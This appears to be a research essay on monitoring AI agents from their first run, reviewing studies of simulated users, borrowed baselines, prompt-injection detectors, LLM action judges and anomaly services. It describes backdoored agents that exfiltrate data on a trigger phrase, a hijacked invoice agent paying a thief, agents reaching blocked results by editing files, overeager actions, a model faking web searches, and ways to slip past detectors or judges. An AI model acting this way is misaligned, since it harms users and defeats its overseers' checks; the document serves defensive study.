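Staff read 100 conversations, 50 real and 50 simulated, without the tool calls. They correctly identified 42 of the real ones and 35 of the simulated ones.

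For Nubank's purpose, the simulation was still useful. The same versions scored best and worst in simulation as in real conversations, though the middle two were swapped. The correlation between simulated and real scores was 0.74, but this is weak evidence with only four versions, because unrelated scores would correlate at least that strongly about a quarter of the time. The bank's live tests provide better evidence, since agents that the team had selected with the help of simulation resolved more cases without human support than the agents they replaced.

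Choosing between two versions requires less realism than learning a policy. If simulated customers are equally wordy with both versions, the comparison may still be fair. But a policy takes its limits directly from the traces, so a length limit learned from these conversations would probably be too loose for real customers. The researchers had reserved another 4,000 real conversations for configuring the simulators, and a company with a new agent has no real conversations to use this way.

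Simulated users also tend to make an agent's work too easy. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 simulators play customers in the same 165 airline and shopping tasks. The agent, GPT-5.2, completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. The simulators were more polite, gave more details at the start and complained less when something went wrong. For one simulator, GPT-4o, 1% of messages were short, compared with 29% for people.

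A trial with such customers would give the agent little reason to ask follow-up questions or repeat a search. The graph would then lack these paths, and the policy would block them when a real customer wrote only "where's my refund". More capable models weren't reliably better at playing customers. When Zhou and colleagues told one simulator about the differences they had found, some of its behaviour became more human, but its overall realism score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

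Simulated users also match some groups of people less closely than others. For *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited participants in four countries for a set of shopping tasks. Among Americans, the agent completed 50.6% of tasks for white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Its success rates with simulated users differed on average by 11.7 percentage points from its rates with the first group and by 20.3 points from its rates with the second. The researchers didn't test security policies, but a policy learned only from simulated users could well block legitimate requests from some groups more often than others. Replacing the Claude model that simulated the users with another Claude model also changed the agent's success rate on the full set of tasks by nearly nine points.

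None of these studies learned a policy from simulated runs and then enforced it on real ones. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) reports the closest result, in which a detector that other researchers had trained on 35,000 synthetic traces wrongly flagged 66.7% of benign data. Unlike AgentGuardian, that detector learned from labelled attacks as well as normal runs, but its result shows that a large number of synthetic traces doesn't guarantee a low false alarm rate.

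### Replaying past work

A company that gives an agent an existing job has a better source of tasks. The invoice agent has no traces, but the company has a year of supplier emails that its clerks have already dealt with. Those emails would provide about 1,250 runs, which the agent could complete in far less than a year if it used a test copy of the payment system. The company also knows the outcomes of old invoices. If a supplier complained in March about a missing payment, the company can remove the forged invoice that caused it from the trial run. Any fraud that nobody has discovered would remain in the trial run.

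OpenAI uses a similar method to predict how often a new model will misbehave. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user message and had the new model write the next response. Across 60 comparisons for three models, the predicted and actual rates of misbehaviour correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

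Their largest error for GPT-5.4 was for what they call calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched for something. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses and later found 35.2. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the test and live environments, and changes in what users asked mattered less. A trial of the invoice agent could go wrong in the same way. If the test payment system never fails, the traces will contain no retried payments, and the learned policy may block a retry the first time the real system times out.

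Agents that use many tools are especially hard to replay, because the files and databases have changed since the original run. Williams and colleagues had a language model invent the tools' responses for coding agents inside OpenAI. Another model then compared each simulated ending of a run with the real one and tried to pick out the real one. It chose the simulated ending only 11.6% of the time at first. The rate rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulator had four aids:

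- the original run
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time
- a database of past tool calls and responses
- read-only access to network services

A company can supply the second and fourth, or their equivalents, for a new agent. For the invoice agent, that would mean restoring the purchase order database as it stood on the day each email arrived. The first and third require traces of earlier runs, so a simulation of a new agent's tools will probably be less convincing than OpenAI's.

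Using real emails instead of invented ones also makes the agent less likely to recognise the trial as a test. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations as evaluations or real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of the conversations from conventional tests as evaluations, but only 5.4% of the real ones. The conventional tests were recognisable by features such as exam-style questions, so a plausible handmade invoice might be harder to detect. But if an agent does recognise a trial and behaves more carefully than usual, the traces will omit the shortcuts it takes in ordinary work. The policy will then block those shortcuts, which may improve security but will cause more interruptions.

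The company also has to decide how many months of email to use. A full year includes month-ends, holidays and annual contracts, while the latest month is a better guide to current suppliers and prices. Williams and colleagues used conversations from a long period and later concluded that recent ones might have been better, because rates of misbehaviour often changed more while one model was in use than from one model to the next. The company could learn the policy from the first eleven months and test it on the twelfth, with a few forged invoices added. Unlike AgentGuardian's test, this would measure false alarms on work that arrived after the examples the policy learned from.

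## Borrowing a baseline from other agents and users

A company without a year of old invoices to replay may still be able to use records from other agents. The invoice agent's vendor might hold thousands of traces from other customers, or the company might already run a similar agent in another department. The security team could build the new agent's first baseline from those traces, then rely more on the agent's own record as it grows.

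### Combining the group's record with the agent's own

Some invoices arrive without a purchase order number, and the agent then replies to the supplier straight after reading the email. The pair count described earlier gave such a run the highest possible score, because the baseline was a single trace with nothing like it. Suppose the vendor finds that this happens in 4% of runs at its other customers. A detector can combine that rate with the agent's own record:

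estimated rate = (*k* · *p*₀ + *x*) / (*k* + *n*)

Here *p*₀ is the group's rate, *n* is the number of runs the agent has completed, and *x* is the number of those runs in which the event occurred. The constant *k* sets how many of the agent's own runs the group's record counts as. Setting *k* to 50 is equivalent to assuming that the agent has already completed 50 runs, two of which lacked an order number.

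Now suppose this company's suppliers are more forgetful than most:

| Agent's own runs (*n*) | Runs without an order number (*x*) | Rate in the agent's own runs | Weighted estimate | Group's share of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none yet | 4.0% | 100% |
| 10 | 1 | 10% | 5.0% | 83% |
| 200 | 30 | 15% | 12.8% | 20% |

After two days, only one invoice in ten has lacked a number, which is very little evidence, so the estimate rises by just one percentage point. If all ten invoices had included a number, the estimate would have fallen to 3.3% rather than zero, so the detector would still treat a missing number as possible. After 40 working days, the estimate depends mostly on the company's own invoices.

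The right value of *k* depends on how much the members of the group differ. In the usual statistical model behind this formula, the members' true rates follow a beta distribution with mean *p*₀ and variance *V*, and

*k* = *p*₀(1 − *p*₀)/*V* − 1

A *k* of 50 corresponds to customers whose rates have a standard deviation of about 2.7 percentage points. If the standard deviation were 10 points, *k* would be about 3, and the group's record would carry less weight than one day of the agent's own work. Collecting more traces from those customers would make *p*₀ more accurate but wouldn't raise *k*, because the customers would still differ just as much.

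A cruder version of the formula needs no group. *Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez et al., 2026) estimates which step an agent will take next by adding one to the count of every possible step. This is the weighted start with the same *p*₀ for every step and *k* equal to the number of steps. With the invoice agent's four tools, it would give a direct reply a starting rate of 25%, far above the 4% estimated from other customers' records.

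Cho and colleagues then score a run by averaging −log₂ of each step's estimated probability, so rarer steps add more to the score. A direct reply would add 4.6 on the invoice agent's first day and 3.0 after 200 runs, before averaging.

*Agentic-Priors* (2026), a study of learning people's preferences from a few choices, includes a fuller version among its benchmarks. This benchmark estimates the average preferences of earlier users and how much those users vary, then uses both as the starting point for each new user.

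### Peer groups and inherited profiles

Security teams already borrow baselines for human staff from peer groups, sets of people who should behave alike. Lin (2016) explains the idea in *Who Do I Belong To?*, written for the security vendor Exabeam. When someone opens an application for the first time, the system raises or lowers the risk score depending on whether that person's peers typically open it.

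Sentinel, Microsoft's security monitoring service, compares each user or other entity with its own history, its peers and the whole organisation. Microsoft also applies this kind of analysis to non-human identities in Amazon's cloud.

Peers' payment records could provide the most important evidence for the invoice agent. If 40 of the vendor's other customers pay Norwood Paper into the account ending 3306, and none has ever paid the account ending 9051, the new agent's detector could use this pattern to stop the theft on its first day. The vendor would need its customers' permission to use their records this way.

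Customers of different vendors would also need a common format for sharing such records. *Agent Event Behaviour Analysis (AEBA)* (Sharif, 2026) proposes rules for exchanging baselines and peer groups between monitoring systems. It is an individual proposal, not an adopted standard.

Placing a newcomer in the right group can itself be a cold start problem. Splunk, another security vendor, forms some of its peer groups from patterns in people's activity, such as logins. Those groups can include only accounts with some activity, which a brand-new agent doesn't have. The security team can instead group agents by facts it knows in advance, such as their tools, instructions and the department they work for.

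The easiest case is a new copy of an agent that the company already runs. Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, constantly starts and stops copies of a program. Each copy runs in a pod, and a set of pods shares a specification called a Deployment. Hirschberg (2026), in *AI Workload Baseline and Drift Detection*, argues that a separate baseline for each pod never settles, because learning one takes hours or days and many pods last only minutes or a few hours. Hirschberg's company, ARMO, sells a product that attaches the baseline to the Deployment instead, so a new pod inherits it immediately.

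Inheriting a profile is equivalent to using the weighted start with a very large *k*. This makes sense for identical copies doing identical work, since *V* is close to zero. It would also suit the 30-second agents mentioned earlier. But the first pod of a new Deployment has no profile to inherit, and after a model update, later pods can inherit a profile that describes how the agent behaved before the update.

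### Whether a baseline carries over to another model

The vendor's other customers may run the invoice agent on a different model. Sanna tested whether detectors still work after such a change, using 1,198 traces from six models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 4 Maverick. The agents worked on tasks such as web research and debugging.

Half the traces came from agents with a simulated backdoor, meaning hidden behaviour that begins when a trigger appears. Some of these agents had malicious examples in their instructions, which led them to collect and reveal data when a request contained a phrase such as "employee records". Others had altered tools that copied what they read to a simulated outside address and then returned normal results.

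Sanna trained a detector for each of six models on 160 traces, using 51 measurements such as the number of files the agent read and the delay between steps. Each detector then classified 40 new traces from every model. Average accuracy was 92.7% on the model a detector was trained on and 49.2% on the others. Half the test traces had backdoors, so random guessing would have scored 50%. Having all six detectors vote raised accuracy only to 62.8%, since most of them were near chance on any given model's traces.

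A single detector did much better, reaching 90.6% accuracy, when Sanna trained it on traces from all six models and labeled each trace with the model that produced it. But a pooled detector without those labels reached 89.8%, a difference of roughly two traces in a test set of about 240, so nearly all the benefit came from having examples from every model.

A company adopting a new model doesn't have those examples. Sanna considers 200 traces per model sufficient, but half of them must come from backdoored agents, and few companies could supply those traces. Sanna also didn't train a detector on five models and test it on the sixth, which would have been closest to this company's situation.

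Sanna compared the average of each measurement across the models to find out what had gone wrong. In the table, "stable" means the standard deviation between models was less than 20% of the mean, and "unstable" means it was at least 80%.

| Type of measurement | Total | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence, such as repeated pairs of actions | 15 | 8 | 0 |
| Data flow, such as the size of outputs | 14 | 4 | 2 |
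| Tool use, such as the number of files read | 12 | 2 | 1 |
| Timing, such as the delay between steps | 10 | 2 | 5 |

Sequence measurements carried over best, but they weren't enough on their own to identify backdoored agents. A few may have carried over well only because they hardly varied. The number of dependencies between steps, for instance, had a spread of 0.000.

Timing carried over worst, and the models may not be the only cause. Each model ran on its provider's own hardware, so differences in server load and network speed also affected the delays. A company that runs two models on the same machines might find timing more useful than Sanna did.

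The simulated backdoors had a pronounced effect, with agents given the malicious examples reading 12.3 files on average, compared with 2.1 for normal agents. That gap is hard to reconcile with Sanna's finding that even the best single measurement separated the two groups only weakly on every model. Real attackers could imitate normal activity, which Sanna didn't test. The study is good evidence that a detector can fail completely on a new model, but its exact accuracy figures may not apply to real backdoors.

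Other research supports the finding about sequences. Cho and colleagues studied four models that handled customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. From each model's traces, they built a map of which step can follow which, much like AgentGuardian's graph. One model's map covered, on average, 96.2% to 99.0% of the steps in another model's runs, depending on the business. They conclude that the order of steps depends more on the tools, tasks and prompts than on the model.

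But whether a run stayed on the map did not help predict whether the agent would complete its task. Cho and colleagues got useful predictions only by adding measurements such as error rates, message lengths and how surprising each step was, and these carried over less well between models. AUROC, the chance that a predictor ranks a random failed run as riskier than a random successful one (0.5 is guessing), averaged 0.877 when the predictor came from the same model and 0.786 when it came from another.

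Both studies found that the order of steps carried over best but was the least useful for detecting attacks. A map of the steps another customer's invoice agent takes would probably suit the new agent, even if the two ran on different models. But like AgentGuardian's graph, it would not detect the theft.

One detector has worked on a new model with little loss in performance. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenClawBench*, fine-tuned a language model to judge from an agent's whole trace whether the agent had acted carelessly, for example by ignoring an error or writing to an outside system before checking its facts. They trained it on traces from five models and tested it on a sixth. Its F1 score, which is high only when a detector finds most anomalies and raises few false alarms, was 0.767, compared with 0.793 when the training data included the sixth model.

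Several differences could explain why this worked and Sanna's transfers didn't. Liu and colleagues trained on five models instead of one and on thousands of traces instead of 160, and their detector used the text itself instead of 51 summary numbers. All six models also ran in the same agent software. But the anomalies were the agents' own mistakes, and a language model had labelled most of them. Activity caused by an attacker's instructions might look quite different, so a vendor can't assume that a detector that finds agents' mistakes will also find hijacked agents.

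### Predicting what a new user will allow

Other users' choices can also give an agent a starting point. A personal assistant with a new user doesn't know which information that user is willing to share. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, tried to predict these choices. They asked about 200 Americans to imagine training an assistant and decide which of their details it could give to tools such as a travel booking service. The tests used 7,563 choices from 181 of these people. They included only firm answers ("always share" or "never share"), not requests for the assistant to ask again.

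One system uses collaborative filtering, a technique from recommender systems that finds people with similar past choices and predicts that the user will choose as they did. A language model then predicts whether the user would allow each new request, based on the most confident of these predictions and the user's own past choices, age, education and attitudes to privacy.

The table shows how the results changed with the user's history. The last row is a comparison with a program that allows everything.

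| User's history | Accuracy | Refused items wrongly shared | Permitted items wrongly withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.9% | 30.6% | 34.3% |
| 1 to 4 requests | 77.7% | 25.4% | 20.9% |
| Full (4 to 16 requests) | 85.1% | 15.2% | 14.8% |
| Any (always allow) | 69.3% | 100% | 0% |

People chose "always share" 5,244 times, or 69.3% of the total. A program that always allowed sharing would be more accurate than the system with no history, but it would also share every item people had refused to share. Accuracy is a poor measure here because it counts withholding someone's film preferences the same as leaking their passport number.

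Using a new user's first one to four requests raised accuracy by 10.8 percentage points, although one request could involve several choices. An assistant could ask a new user a few questions and then predict their other choices much better than from age and attitudes alone.

The other users' contribution is less clear. With a full history, adding collaborative filtering raised the language model's score from 84.4% to 85.1% and lowered the share of refused items that the model gave away from 17.9% to 15.2%. Wu and colleagues don't report the same comparison for short histories, where borrowed choices should matter most. For a user with no past choices, collaborative filtering has nothing to match, so the system must rely mainly on the user's profile.

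The system can also leave a choice to the user when its prediction is uncertain. When Wu and colleagues accepted only the most confident predictions, accuracy rose to 94.4%, but the user had to make the other 74% of the choices. That may be reasonable for a new user, because each of those choices also adds to the history.

A correct prediction of what a user would decide can still be unsafe to follow, because people often share too much. In some questions, the assistant requested information that the task didn't need. When participants mistakenly thought it was necessary, they shared it 78% of the time. The invoice agent could learn bad habits in the same way. If clerks at other companies usually approve a changed bank account without phoning the supplier, a system that learned from them would recommend paying the account ending 9051.

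### When the group is a poor guide

Two agents can seem similar and still be too different to share a baseline. Abbasi and colleagues trained five detectors on one collection of agent traces, AgentDrift, and tested them on another, AgentDojo. Both contain hijacked agents doing office work such as banking and email. Every detector had an AUROC between 0.47 and 0.52, no better than guessing. One design that failed this test reached 0.996 when trained on AgentDojo itself, so the attacks weren't inherently hard to find.

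That design had learned quirks of the data. In AgentDrift's training set, the text "2026" appears in 74% of the harmless traces but only 5% of the hijacked ones, so its absence helps to identify an attack there but is useless elsewhere. A vendor's traces could contain similar quirks, such as a date format that only its largest customer uses.

Adjusting the alarm threshold to local conditions fixes only part of the problem. In another test, Abbasi and colleagues moved detectors to an unfamiliar field of work and reset their thresholds using 200 unlabelled local runs. One detector's false alarm rate fell from 50–72% in the individual fields to an average of 22–31%. After the reset, another detector caught only 12–27% of hijacked runs, assuming that 2% of runs were attacks.

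Training one detector on data from dissimilar agents can also make it less accurate for one of them. *TripletAD* (2026) describes detectors that locate the step at which an agent's run went wrong. The researchers had 311 traces of an agent doing simulated household tasks and 899 of agents answering questions about videos. Every method they tried was less accurate on the household tasks when they trained one detector on both sets instead of one for each.

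However, a detector can sometimes work on tasks very different from those it was trained on. *TrajAD* (2026) reports a detector of agents' errors that was trained on mathematics, reasoning, coding and web tasks and still worked on simulated physical tasks, though it had more trouble locating the errors. Like Liu and colleagues' detector, it looked for mistakes, not attacks.

A vendor can check a group before lending its baseline. It can treat an established customer as new and measure how many of that customer's normal runs a baseline from the others would flag. Repeating this for each customer would show which ones belong together and provide the variance needed to set *k*. This check measures only false alarms, unless the vendor also has examples of attacks.

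A baseline borrowed from a well-chosen group can still be wrong for an unusual member. Wu and colleagues' system predicted one person's choices with only 49% accuracy. This person readily shared information about travel, health and their home but tended to refuse requests involving money, shopping and social life, so their choices about one set of topics led to wrong predictions about the other.

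The company with forgetful suppliers could have a similar problem if the vendor sets *k* too high. Suppose the vendor assumes that its customers' rates have a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, which makes *k* about 383. After 200 runs, 30 of them without an order number, the estimate would be 7.8%, about half the true rate. After those 40 working days, the detector would still treat normal invoices as unusual. An unusual customer therefore needs a smaller *k* or a way to leave the group.

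Some items have no record anywhere, like the unrated films described earlier. A language model can make guesses about such items from their descriptions, which is one reason Wu and colleagues combined one with collaborative filtering. In the invoice agent's case, no customer has paid either the thief's newly opened account or the account of an honest local supplier that works only for this company. The group's records can't distinguish the two, so the clerk would have to check both.

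People also disagree most about some of the riskiest items. In Wu and colleagues' study, choices about account credentials and passport documents varied far more than choices about hobbies and music. The system was right about hobbies every time but about payment details only 59% of the time, and in most of its payment errors it withheld details that people were willing to share. Borrowed choices can spare a new user many trivial questions, but the assistant should still ask about payments.

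Peer comparison can hide an attack that affects the whole group. Agents from one vendor often share tools, and one malicious component could steal data from every agent that uses it, as Sanna's altered tools show. Suppose an update to the vendor's email tool makes 30% of the invoice agents send purchase orders to an outside address. If the vendor recalculates *p*₀ from that week's traces, the new agent starts with an expected rate of 30%, and sending a purchase order to a stranger looks normal. Lin's rule would lower the risk score for the same reason.

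The vendor can reduce this danger by calculating *p*₀ from older traces and comparing the whole group with its own past. A sudden rise from zero to 30% would be obvious. But if the tool was malicious from the beginning, the older traces contain the theft too, and the company needs a rule or detector that doesn't depend on them.

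## Detecting attacks without a history of the agent

A detector can work on an agent's first run if it uses information from outside the agent's own traces. Some detectors contain descriptions of attacks on other systems. Others use a language model to check whether an action fits the task.

### Signatures of known attacks

A signature describes something that attackers are known to do. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Threat Detection overview* lists dozens of signatures for agents that run on its servers. A watcher program reads the processes, scripts and software libraries on the agent's machine, and other detectors read audit logs. They look for signs such as:

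- a program on a list of malicious software
- a web address on Google's list of unsafe sites
- a search for passwords or private keys
- a reverse shell, which is a connection that lets an outsider type commands on the machine
- a database table copied outside the organisation

Most of these checks compare an event with a list or a fixed rule, so they should take very little computation per run. Google analyzes scripts with a machine-learning model, which can flag malicious code that isn't on any list. But the watcher can take up to a minute to start, so the 30-second agent described earlier might finish before monitoring begins.

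Signatures like these wouldn't help the invoice agent much. It doesn't run programs, and a payment to the account ending 9051 looks like any other payment. A list of accounts reported by fraud victims might include that account, but only if the thief had used it before.

Broader patterns can also flag most normal runs. *StepShield* (2026) tested a pattern-based detector that caught 86% of runs by rogue agents but also flagged 78% of normal runs. Flagging 78% of all runs at random would have caught about 78% of the rogue ones, so the detector did only slightly better than chance.

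### Screening what the agent reads

A prompt injection detector is usually a small model that reads each tool output before the agent does and blocks any that seem to contain planted instructions. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) evaluated fifteen detectors on tool outputs from AgentDojo and from τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. Liu obtained harmless outputs by running the correct tool calls for each task without a model, then planted attacks in the data, repeated the calls and labelled as injected every output that changed.

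The table shows four of the detectors. The last three columns give the percentage of injections each detector caught when Liu set its threshold to flag 1% of harmless inputs. BIPIA is an older benchmark of emails, tables and code with planted instructions.

| Detector | Harmless AgentDojo outputs flagged at default setting | AgentDojo tasks this would stop | Caught, AgentDojo | Caught, τ-bench | Caught, BIPIA |
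|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |

PIGuard was the best of the fifteen on BIPIA and one of the worst on AgentDojo, where it gave the harmless message "Password updated." its maximum score. Its training data included 1,116 BIPIA examples and most of the attack instructions used in the τ-bench test, though those instructions appeared as short prompts instead of text inside a tool's output. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs containing those instructions and 55.8% of the outputs containing instructions that weren't in its training data, so training on the wording didn't help. The Horizon-Labs training data that Liu checked contained none of the test attacks, but the developers had trained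 the detector on documents and tool responses with planted instructions.

These detectors therefore have their own cold start problem when a tool's output doesn't resemble their training data. A company can check for this before the agent's first run by calling the invoice tools on old records and counting how many harmless outputs the detector flags. It should also count how many runs the detector would stop. The invoice agent reads four outputs per run, so if each has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the detector will stop about 4% of runs, or one a week.

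Liu used only published attacks, and an attacker who adapted to a particular detector would probably get past it more often. The thief could also leave out the small print and list the account ending 9051 under "bank details" on a forged invoice, which would then contain no planted instruction to detect.

### Asking a language model about each action

A language-model judge can instead examine what the agent is about to do. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a judge that approves or blocks actions by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The judge reads the user's messages, the agent's tool calls and a set of instructions, which include more than twenty default rules against actions such as sending internal data outside the user's company. It treats anything the user didn't ask for as unauthorised.

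To save compute, auto mode allows edits to files inside the project and calls to read-only tools without consulting the judge. For other calls, the judge first gives a one-word answer, leaning towards blocking. If it answers "block", it reconsiders the call, reasoning step by step.

In a test on 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic's staff, the first stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless calls, and the two stages together blocked 0.4%. But the second stage also let through some dangerous actions that the first had caught, which raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases in which Claude Code had gone beyond what the user wanted.

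A similar judge for the invoice agent would need to check only the payment and the reply, or about 50 calls a week. At Anthropic's rates, about four of those would go to the slower stage, and the judge would wrongly block one call every five weeks.

Other tests in 2026 produced very different error rates. Liu had two general-purpose models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, read the user's request and each tool output. This requires one model call per output, which costs more than running a small detector. Ji, Li and colleagues tested Claude Code's auto mode on requests with a clear goal but an unclear scope (*Measuring the Permission Gate*, 2026). Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports later tests of the same system.

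| Test | Legitimate cases flagged | Dangerous cases missed |
|---|---|---|
| Liu: tool outputs from AgentDojo and τ-bench | 1% (set in advance) | 22% to 46% |
| *StepShield*: runs by rogue agents | 5.6% | 4.6% |
| Anthropic: staff's tool calls and 52 overeager actions | 0.4% | 17% |
| Anthropic: 1,000 synthetic data thefts | not measured | 5.7% |
| Anthropic: 1,053 dangerous commands | not reported | 11% |
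| Ji and colleagues: ambiguous requests | 31.9% | 70.3% |

The 17% figure comes from few cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the judge identified the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. For example, it might treat "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the project's history.

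Ambiguous requests make this mistake more likely, which may explain much of the gap between Anthropic's results and those of Ji and colleagues. Their figures in the table cover only the 160 actions that the judge evaluated. Another 93 never reached it, because auto mode allows edits to project files without the judge's review. When the usual command was unavailable, agents often got the same result by editing a file. Across all 253 actions, auto mode missed 81.0% of the dangerous ones. A judge will therefore probably perform much worse on a vague request like "deal with today's supplier emails" than on clear instructions.

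Human reviewers may do even worse than the judge. The 1,053 dangerous commands came from an experiment in which Anthropic asked paid testers to approve or reject a coding agent's actions. The testers rejected 13.6% of the commands, compared with 89% for the judge. Their rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 prompts, while the judge's stayed flat. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so a clerk responsible for the company's money might be more careful.

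In a test where 8.1% of runs were rogue, about 60% of the *StepShield* judge's alerts were correct. That share would fall below 2% at the invoice vendor's rate of one rogue run in a thousand.

### What the judge should read

An attacker's text can fool a judge that reads it, just as it can fool the agent. *ScopeJudge* (2026) compares five judge designs by how much text the judge must process and how much of it an attacker could have written. The design that processes the least text reads only a fixed policy and the proposed tool call, while the one that processes the most reads the whole transcript. In another design, a second copy of the model summarises each tool output for the judge. The attacker still has some influence, because the summariser reads the original text.

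Anthropic withholds tool outputs from its judge for this reason. It also withholds the agent's own explanations, so that the agent can't persuade the judge to approve an action. Including both made the judge worse at catching overeager actions. A version that read only the tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked actions users had plainly requested.

However, the judge can't tell where the agent found a piece of information. In the hijacked invoice run, it would see the clerk's request and then a payment of $1,840 to the account ending 9051. The clerk never mentioned an account number, so the judge would have no more reason to block this payment than one to the account ending 3306. It would have a better chance of stopping the email to an outside address, since the clerk didn't ask for one. If the judge could read the invoice, it might notice the suspicious small print,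 but the thief could add a line to manipulate the judge too.

The company could give the judge the supplier register, which outsiders can't edit. Anthropic improved its judge in a similar way, mainly by adding reliable facts about the environment, such as whether a code repository is public. Afterward, the judge's miss rate on synthetic attacks created by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, fell from 12% to 7%. For the invoice agent, though, an ordinary rule that checks payments against the register would be cheaper and more predictable than a judge.

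It can be hard to tell how much a judge contributes when the agent already resists attacks well. In a test Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models running in auto mode. But the average success rate against its latest models without auto mode was only 0.09%, so the test is weak evidence of the judge's effect.

### Google's Agent Anomaly Detection

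Google combines statistical detection with a language-model judge in a service for agents on its own platform. *Google's new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported in September that the service was available only as a private preview. The service runs alongside the signature detectors described above, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Introduces Unique AI Agent Identities in New Gemini Enterprise Platform*.

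Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes three layers:

1. Light statistical and machine-learning models scan every session and pick out unusual ones.
2. A reasoning model reads those sessions, decides whether each is a threat and explains why.
3. A closer analysis examines individual tool calls, including how their arguments changed during the conversation.

This keeps the cost down, because only the sessions picked by the first layer receive the more expensive analysis. It also means that the other two layers can't detect an attack in a session the first layer misses. The documentation doesn't specify how much earlier traffic the first layer needs, or whether it compares an agent with its own past or with other agents. Unless the first layer uses fixed limits, it needs other sessions for comparison. The second layer could in principle judge an agent's first session, since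 it looks for general signs such as an agent abandoning its assigned role. The third needs only the history within the conversation it is analyzing.

Pogorelec gives the example of a user who asks an inventory agent for 100 items at a time until the agent has listed the entire catalogue. The agent breaks no rule and produces no error. If customers normally look up three or four items, this session is suspicious, but on the agent's first day it could just as easily be a routine stocktake.

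The service also can't enrol an agent that has no telemetry, meaning logs and traces of its activity. Even with telemetry, the service analyses nothing until the customer turns it on. A company could get around this by giving the invoice agent a harmless test run before it starts work.

A larger limitation is that Google analyzes the logs separately, after the agent has acted, so that its service doesn't slow the agent down. By then the agent will already have scheduled the payment to the thief, and an alert would help only if someone saw it in time to cancel the payment. Google also plans to let customers write their own detectors and test them on past traffic, but a new agent has no past traffic.

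### What a history adds

*TraceAegis* tested five language models with and without a profile learned from normal traces, which partly shows how much a model gains from a history. In the tests, one simulated agent read patients' symptoms and recommended clinic departments, and another submitted purchase requests for a car manufacturer.

TraceAegis first arranges an agent's tools into levels by the earliest position at which each appears in the traces. Tools that can appear in either order share a level. For the clinic agent, the tool that lists symptom keywords is on the first level, the one that recommends departments is on the second, and the 18 departments' checklists are on the third. TraceAegis then splits each trace into short units with one tool from each level, such as "keywords, recommendation, orthopaedics".

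Next, a language model writes the conditions under which each unit occurs and merges similar cases. If one patient with knee pain and another with arm pain both went to orthopaedics, the rule lists both symptoms. When a new trace arrives, TraceAegis flags any unit that hasn't appeared before. If there are none, a language model checks whether the units' conditions match the rules.

Both steps could fail with the invoice agent. Suppose one trace contains a legitimate invoice with no order number, so the agent emails a reply right after reading it. That moves "send email" up to the second level, and the published algorithm then moves "schedule payment" to the same level as "look up purchase order". The profile no longer requires a lookup before a payment. The condition check is lenient, since two sets of conditions match if any one pair of items is similar. If the supplier's name matched, a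 different account number might still pass.

The researchers collected 1,300 benign and 300 abnormal traces for each agent. Half of the abnormal traces contained an unfamiliar sequence, such as a search for sensitive files. The other half followed a familiar sequence but made a wrong choice, such as sending a patient with back pain to psychiatry.

In the table, precision is the share of flagged traces that were abnormal, and recall is the share of abnormal traces that the detector flagged. Each cell gives the result for the model alone, then for TraceAegis using the same model.

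| Model | Clinic precision | Clinic recall | Procurement precision | Procurement recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 59% → 72% | 76% → 93% | 98% → 77% | 35% → 71% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 98% → 93% | 78% → 97% | 96% → 94% | 49% → 93% |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 79% → 86% | 58% → 94% | 89% → 99% | 39% → 86% |
| Qwen3-235B | 88% → 92% | 82% → 97% | 97% → 88% | 75% → 93% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 94% → 97% | 78% → 96% | 95% → 93% | 76% → 93% |

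Recall rose in all ten comparisons, but precision fell in five. The scores are consistent with a test set of 300 benign and 300 abnormal traces. On that assumption, GPT-OSS-120B's false alarm rate for the clinic agent rose from 2% to almost 8%.

The profile helped most when the right choice depended on the company's own arrangements. Among procurement traces with a familiar sequence but a wrong choice, GPT-OSS-120B caught 13 of 150 without the profile and 130 with it. For the clinic agent, the figures were 120 and 149. General knowledge is enough to tell that back pain isn't normally a reason to see a psychiatrist, but identifying which division of a particular company handles supplier audits requires information about that company.

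This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of history. The paper doesn't report what instructions or background information the general models received, or how many traces were used to build the profile. If the test used 300 benign traces, at most 1,000 were left for the profile. A general model might have done much better with a written list of the company's divisions, which requires no traces. The two agents also follow fixed workflows, so their traces are easier to profile than those of an agent that often changes its approach.

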